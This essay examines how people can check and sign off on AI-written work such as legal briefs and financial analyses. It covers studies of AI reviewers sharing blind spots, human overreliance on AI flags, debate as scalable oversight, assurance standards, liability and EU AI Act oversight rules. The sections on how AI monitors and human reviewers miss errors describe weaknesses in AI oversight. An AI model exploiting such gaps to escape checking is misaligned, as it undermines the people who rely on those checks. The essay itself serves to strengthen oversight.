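Citations have right answers, but Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI on a task where the best available standard is expert opinion. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and that the researchers felt strongly confident about.

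The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the experts' choices 77% of the time. They think future models could close the gap with people, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

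The experts were also an uncertain standard, since their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the AI had used little reasoning and no web search. More time might improve both the human and AI scores. Still, a signer who used one of these models to decide which research plan to approve would do little better than chance.

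AI does much better at research when it can see the results of its choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. The two tests measure different skills, so success at doing research is weak evidence that a model can review a proposal before anyone has tried it.

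### Shared blind spots

Adding a second AI reviewer is an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on exactly the same items, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, the chance that both miss an error is

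m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together miss 12%, three times as many as the independent calculation suggests.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

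The same problem arises when one AI checks another's work. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that if an error is consistent in a model's training data, the model will repeat it however often someone asks it to check its answer. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument points to a weakness in tests with planted errors. An AI reviewer may catch 85% of the errors researchers invented but far fewer of those a similar model made because it had learned the wrong rule.

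An AI reviewer from another company helps only if it makes different errors from the model that did the work. Giving the reviewer outside evidence may help more, because a model that misremembers a case can correct itself by reading the case. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the citation errors with search tools and 58.2% without them.

Agreement between reviewers is a poor test of whether they are right. Jarmak points out that two graders who approve everything agree 100% of the time. Two who each approve a random 90% of the work agree 82% of the time.

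The signer is also not fully independent of the AI reviewer. In the 2026 mammography study, radiologists found 71% of the cancers the AI had left unmarked when they couldn't see its marks, but only 39% when they could. If an AI reviewer misses 20% of errors and a signer reacts to its flags as those radiologists did, about 12% of errors get past both of them, compared with 6% if she reads the work without the flags. She would do better to read the most important parts before looking at the flags.

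### Making the human check quicker

People also rely less on wrong AI answers when checking takes less effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI showed its route, because checking the route was easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus for a right answer.

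A fluent explanation can make readers rely more on a wrong answer if they can't test the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

For the lawyer with thirty citations, a useful source would be a link that opens each case at the passage the brief relies on. If that cut her reading from twenty minutes a case to five, the full check would take eleven and a half hours instead of nineteen, and her checking cost ratio would fall from 0.95 to about 0.58. She would have to watch for passages that mean something else in context, such as an argument that a court states in full and rejects two pages later.

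Links do little to shorten the eight hours she spends on analysis and missing arguments. *Position* says that retrieving documents can verify what a source says but not how the AI reasoned from it. A short trace, or record of the AI's steps, can help a little with omissions. If it shows that the AI never searched for decisions from the appeal court that will hear her case, she knows to look there. A search log is also better evidence than the AI's own account of its reasoning, which often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

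Some of this checking could serve more than one signer. Liu, Li and colleagues propose "knowledge objects", which record a piece of AI reasoning along with its evidence, its limits and the names of the people who have checked it. Later users could then build on those checks. This would work much better for a standard clause or calculation than for a brief on a new question.

### Supervising work that people can't easily judge

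Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI whose work people cannot readily judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. A nineteen-hour check of a brief fits that description even though the lawyer is able to do it.

In debate, one of the field's main ideas, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was real. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

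The lawyer could do something similar by asking a second AI to write the other side's best reply. If the reply cites a controlling case that her brief omits, she can look it up and read it in under half an hour. The AI has then done the searching that makes omissions so hard to find, and she only has to judge the result. A reply that contains nothing new is much weaker evidence, because both AIs may have missed the same case. The story experiment was also easier because everything the debaters needed was in a single text.

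### When a signer may rely on an automated check

Before a signer skips part of her own check because an AI has done it, she should know how often that AI misses errors in similar work. This is easier to measure for an AI than for a person, because a firm can test an AI reviewer on hundreds of planted errors in an afternoon and repeat the test whenever the model changes. If the reviewer catches 59 in a row, its miss rate on that kind of error is probably below 5%. The firm should also include real mistakes that people have found in earlier drafts by the model that wrote the work, since planted errors may not include the kinds that both models overlook.

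Suppose 5% of the cases cited in AI-written briefs don't support the point. At the earlier costs of $100 to read a case and $5,000 for an error, reading is worthwhile when more than 2% of cases are wrong, so the lawyer should read all thirty. Now suppose she first runs an AI reviewer that catches 83% of these errors and wrongly flags 40% of sound citations, which are roughly GPT-5's rates. Only about 1.5% of the unflagged cases will be wrong, so she can read just the thirteen or so flagged cases, which takes a little over four hours. But if the reviewer shares the blind spots of the AI that wrote the brief and catches only half of its errors, about 4% of the unflagged cases will be wrong, and she has to read those too.

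This saving also depends on her investigating each flag properly. When more than half of the flags are false alarms, she may start dismissing them unread. If she lets the AI fix whatever it flags, she is again signing work that nobody has checked.

A Florida federal court seems to rule out relying on a machine to do the checking. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras Breakbulk Ocean Navigation Enterprises LLC* (2025), two lawyers signed a filing that cited an invented case. One had used AI for legal research for the first time, and neither checked the citation. The court said that lawyers must carefully check every citation, fact and argument, and cannot delegate that job to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology".

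A sensible reading of this is that a lawyer may use technology to check, but has to judge the result herself and answer for it under Rule 11. A literal reading would forbid ordinary legal research, including the searches of the Westlaw and Lexis computer databases that the opposing lawyers used to discover that the case was missing. The court compared AI output to a draft by a law clerk or another lawyer, which a competent lawyer would also check.

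It is difficult to say whether a lawyer does enough if she has tested her AI reviewer and investigates everything it flags, but doesn't read the other cases. The court in *Versant* didn't have to decide that, because the lawyers there had not checked the citation by any method. But the court wrote that lawyers must check every citation, which makes her approach hard to defend. She can use the AI reviewer to decide which cases to read first and most closely, but if she files in that court without looking at the rest, she risks its judges applying that statement literally.

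## What should a signature say when full checking was not done?

If a lawyer has read only the cases her AI reviewer flagged and just signs her name, a judge or client will probably assume she checked everything. She could instead refuse to sign, state how much she checked, or promise to pay for any error, even if she was careful. Institutions that receive AI work, such as patent offices, could also limit how much they accept so their staff have time to check it.

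### Refusing to sign

Readers treat a signature as a reason to skip their own checks. If the work was only partly checked, signing it can leave them worse off than leaving it unsigned, because they would know to be careful with unsigned work.

Accountants have a similar rule for assurance work, in which a practitioner examines someone else's information so that readers can have more confidence in it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces the international standard for such work outside financial audits. Under this standard, if the practitioner can't get enough evidence and a conclusion with reservations would be inadequate for readers, she must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

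Refusing to sign wastes time when a partial check would have been good enough, as in the ten-hour job with 100 hours at stake. A client who can't afford nine hours of checking may also use the AI's version unchecked and accept a 10% chance of a serious error instead of 4%.

### Saying how much was checked

Accountants can also give a weaker statement. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance:

- For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. She then gives a positive opinion. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* points out that this risk is never zero, so no assurance is absolute.
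- For limited assurance, she gathers less evidence and accepts a higher risk. She reports only whether anything has come to her attention that suggests a serious misstatement.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant does specific checks the client has agreed to and reports what she found. She gives no conclusion, so the engagement is not assurance under the standard.

Suppose an AI has written an analysis of a company that a client may buy, with 400 figures taken from the company's accounts. The signer could write one of these:

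- Reasonable assurance: "An AI wrote this analysis. I traced all 400 figures to the accounts, reworked the valuation and searched for important facts it might have left out. In my opinion, it contains no serious error or omission."
- Limited assurance: "An AI wrote this analysis. I read it all and traced the 40 most important figures to the accounts. Nothing has come to my attention that makes me believe it contains a serious error. I did not search for facts it may have left out, and I did much less than I would need to do to give an opinion."
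- Agreed-upon procedures: "An AI wrote this analysis. As agreed, I compared 59 of its 400 figures, chosen at random, with the accounts. All 59 matched. I did not check the other figures, the reasoning or what is missing, and I give no opinion on its conclusions."

A client who reads the last statement can work out that probably fewer than 5% of the figures are wrong, but not whether the valuation makes sense.

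The weakness of limited assurance is that a signer who hardly looked can also truthfully say "nothing has come to my attention." Suppose 10% of the AI's analyses contain a serious error. If the signer's check catches 60% of these errors and she finds none, the chance that the analysis contains one falls to about 4%. If her check catches a third, the chance falls to 7%, and if she only skims and would have noticed nothing, it stays at 10%. Readers therefore need to know what she did and, ideally, what share of planted errors she finds when her firm tests her.

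She should also mention omissions explicitly, because ISAE 3000 counts an omission as a misstatement. Without the sentence about missing facts, a reader could assume her statement covers them.

Graded statements don't suit every kind of work. *What can non-audit assurance do for your business?*, a guide from the accountancy firm AAB, recommends limited assurance for largely objective information but not for complex judgments. By that test, a lawyer could give limited assurance on the citations in a brief but not on its argument about an unsettled point of law. Accountants also work under independence rules, while a lawyer who told the AI what to write is reviewing something close to her own work. She also can't use a weaker statement to escape a legal duty, such as Florida's requirement to state that the authorities in a filing exist.

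### Paying for errors regardless of care

Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm she causes even if she took every reasonable precaution. A signer could accept this liability by contract: "An AI wrote this analysis. I do not claim to have checked it, but I will pay for losses from its errors, up to $1 million."

If the signer bears every loss, she has a reason to do the right amount of checking, and no court has to estimate the AI's error rate afterwards. She also has no reason to pick a tool whose output is harder to check, because she would bear the extra losses.

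But she pays only for errors that somebody traces to her. If clients trace one in five, she will check too little unless a court multiplies the damages by five. Clients might trace only one in a hundred missing arguments, so for those the court would have to multiply the damages by a hundred. She may also be unable to pay for a large loss, and damages cannot reverse a death.

Insurance helps with large losses, but an insured signer has less reason to check unless her premium depends on it. In the ten-hour job with 500 hours at stake, replacing the partial check with the full one lowers the expected loss from 20 hours to five. If an insurer could confirm through planted errors or random audits that she does full checks, it could cut her premium by up to 15 hours' worth in return for seven more hours of work. The insurer would also face the risk that thousands of customers use the same AI model,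 since one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once.

I think the firm should usually pay, because it sets the deadlines, buys the tools and has more money than any employee. Making only the AI's developer liable would give signers less reason to check. The firm could compensate clients for any AI error, while the signer would be responsible only for careless checking. Securities law divides liability between a company and its directors in a similar way.

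### Blaming a person who had little control

Strict liability for individuals would be especially unfair to people who can't control how much they check. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system instead of a person.

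One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Plant managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filter that clogged and started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects to treating those mistakes separately from the design and management that led to them.

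A lawyer who chooses her own tool and deadline has far more control than those operators had. A doctor whose hospital allows her ten seconds to approve each AI-written note is much closer to a crumple zone, because her signature lets the hospital blame her for errors she had no realistic chance of finding.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make this worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Research on how people use algorithms led Green to conclude that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. The rules then make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt, and shift the blame for failures from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

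In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court required a warning about the tool's possible flaws and relied on judges' discretion. Green argues that if the court would not trust COMPAS on its own, it had little evidence that a judge's oversight would make the tool trustworthy. Green would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using the tool.

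The demand for evidence is a good one, and planting errors would be an easy way to provide some. Green's pessimism about human checkers applies less well to some AI work. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, which a judge can't do with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. People can sometimes catch errors even in predictions, and Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

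### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of oversight that Green criticizes. It treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

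- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration and asylum authorities don't need the second person if that requirement is disproportionate under the law.

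These duties do not apply yet. On June 29, 2026, the Council of the European Union voted to adopt amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems (*Voting result*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

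Article 14 doesn't specify how long a person must spend checking or what share of errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls defining "effective" oversight an open problem. Making people aware of automation bias is also unlikely to be enough, since earlier research found that instructions don't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address causes of the bias such as the setting in which people use the system. For example, a hospital could buy a well-designed tool but give its doctors only ten seconds to check each note.

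### Limiting how much work comes in

Article 14 also sets no limit on how much work each person must oversee. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito proposes controlling the amount directly. Reviewers can do their job properly only if

number of submissions × review time for each ≤ total time reviewers have

Suppose a patent office has twice the review time it needs, but its workload grows by 30% a year. It will run out of spare review time in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff would add another 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate would extend the original 2.6 years to about five. A better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because if applications triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half.

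Naito's design has three parts:

1. Software scores each submission by features it can count, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application. It divides each count by the median for the field, treats anything below the median as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the median of all three would score 8 if each feature had equal weight.
2. The office caps its total review time, for example at 100 hours a week. Unfinished work waits until the next week.
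3. Anyone who exceeds the score limit or their allowance of submissions must spend some of their own time on each extra one. For example, they might wait at an office that checks their identity, for two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the limit. If it is eight times the limit, they wait 16 hours.

Submitters wait instead of paying a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting, which would be hard on people who are disabled or live far away. Naito uses it only to show that an office can discourage excess submissions without judging their content or using reviewers' time. Companies could still pay people to wait for them.

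People still review the content of every submission the office processes, so the proposal can't replace checking, but it could protect the time needed for it. If each full check takes nineteen hours, a lawyer with forty hours a week can properly check two AI briefs, but if she accepts ten, she has four hours for each.

The design is for institutions that anyone can submit work to, where errors do serious harm and no mechanical test can find them. Naito has not tried it in practice. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, it delayed overload by a median of three years, from year five to year eight, compared with adding reviewers alone. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, perhaps by asking an AI to rewrite their submissions, most of the simulated offices gained nothing. A limit on submissions per person was more durable, and journals could try one without changing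 the law. Courts would find a limit much harder to justify, because people have a right to bring disputes to them.

### Telling readers and leaving the check to them

Disclosure takes the signer almost no time. She can write "AI-generated, please verify" and let readers decide how much to trust the work, but then they have to do the checking.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what counts as good or bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work they receive. Of those whose written answers were analyzed, 187 people (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream, because senders left reviewing or editing to the recipient. One complained that a request to verify was like "subcontracting the work to ME!" Because the question was open-ended, 18.9% is the share who raised the problem, not how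 often it happens. Far more, 63.6%, said the sender should read and verify the work first.

A label may also lead readers to adjust their trust wrongly. *Flow-by-Flow* cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it had an AI label, whether or not the text was true. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their readers' trust, which gives others a reason not to disclose it.

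Nobody can reliably catch people who use AI without labeling the text. According to studies that Naito cites, widely used detectors mistook more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers for AI writing, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was too inaccurate. Readers therefore can't assume that a person wrote an unlabeled text.

A statement about which checks the signer made is much easier to verify. If she says she compared 59 figures with the accounts, she can keep the list, and an auditor can repeat the comparisons. The statement is also useful no matter who wrote the analysis. So a signer who discloses only one thing should disclose what she checked.

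### Which statement suits which case

The number of readers affects who should do the checking. Suppose a signer does the two-hour check of the ten-hour job and says so, and each reader then spends two hours checking it again. A full check would take the signer seven more hours, which is longer than one reader would spend but shorter than the eight hours four readers would spend in total. With four readers, the full check therefore saves time if it lets them all skip theirs.

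| Kind of work | What the signer should offer |
|---|---|
| One informed reader, reversible harm | A list of the checks she made and what she found |
| Many readers, reversible harm, errors that surface | Limited assurance, with a promise from her firm to correct errors and pay for losses |
| Many readers, errors that stay hidden | Reasonable assurance, after a full check |
| Serious and irreversible harm | Reasonable assurance, or no signature |

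If the signature on an AI summary of customer interviews comes with a list of the checks done, the manager who asked for the summary can decide whether to read the interviews herself. When errors would stay hidden, the list should also include what nobody looked for. Users of a software manual will soon report instructions that don't work, so limited assurance and quick corrections are reasonable. But doctors may follow a medical guideline for years without learning that it omits an important trial, and a promise to pay for errors is worth little to their patients if nobody discovers them. An engineer who can't fully check an AI's design for a bridge should design the bridge herself or leave the AI's design unsigned. An institution that receives more work than its staff can check to these standards also needs to limit what it accepts.

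A legal brief combines several of these situations. Judges and opponents can discover a false citation, but a missing argument usually stays hidden, and losing the case may do lasting harm to the client. The lawyer can't give the court a graded statement in place of the certification it requires, but she can tell her client, "I read all thirty cases and looked for controlling decisions that the brief leaves out, but I did not research the unsettled point from scratch." The client can then pay for that research or accept the risk.
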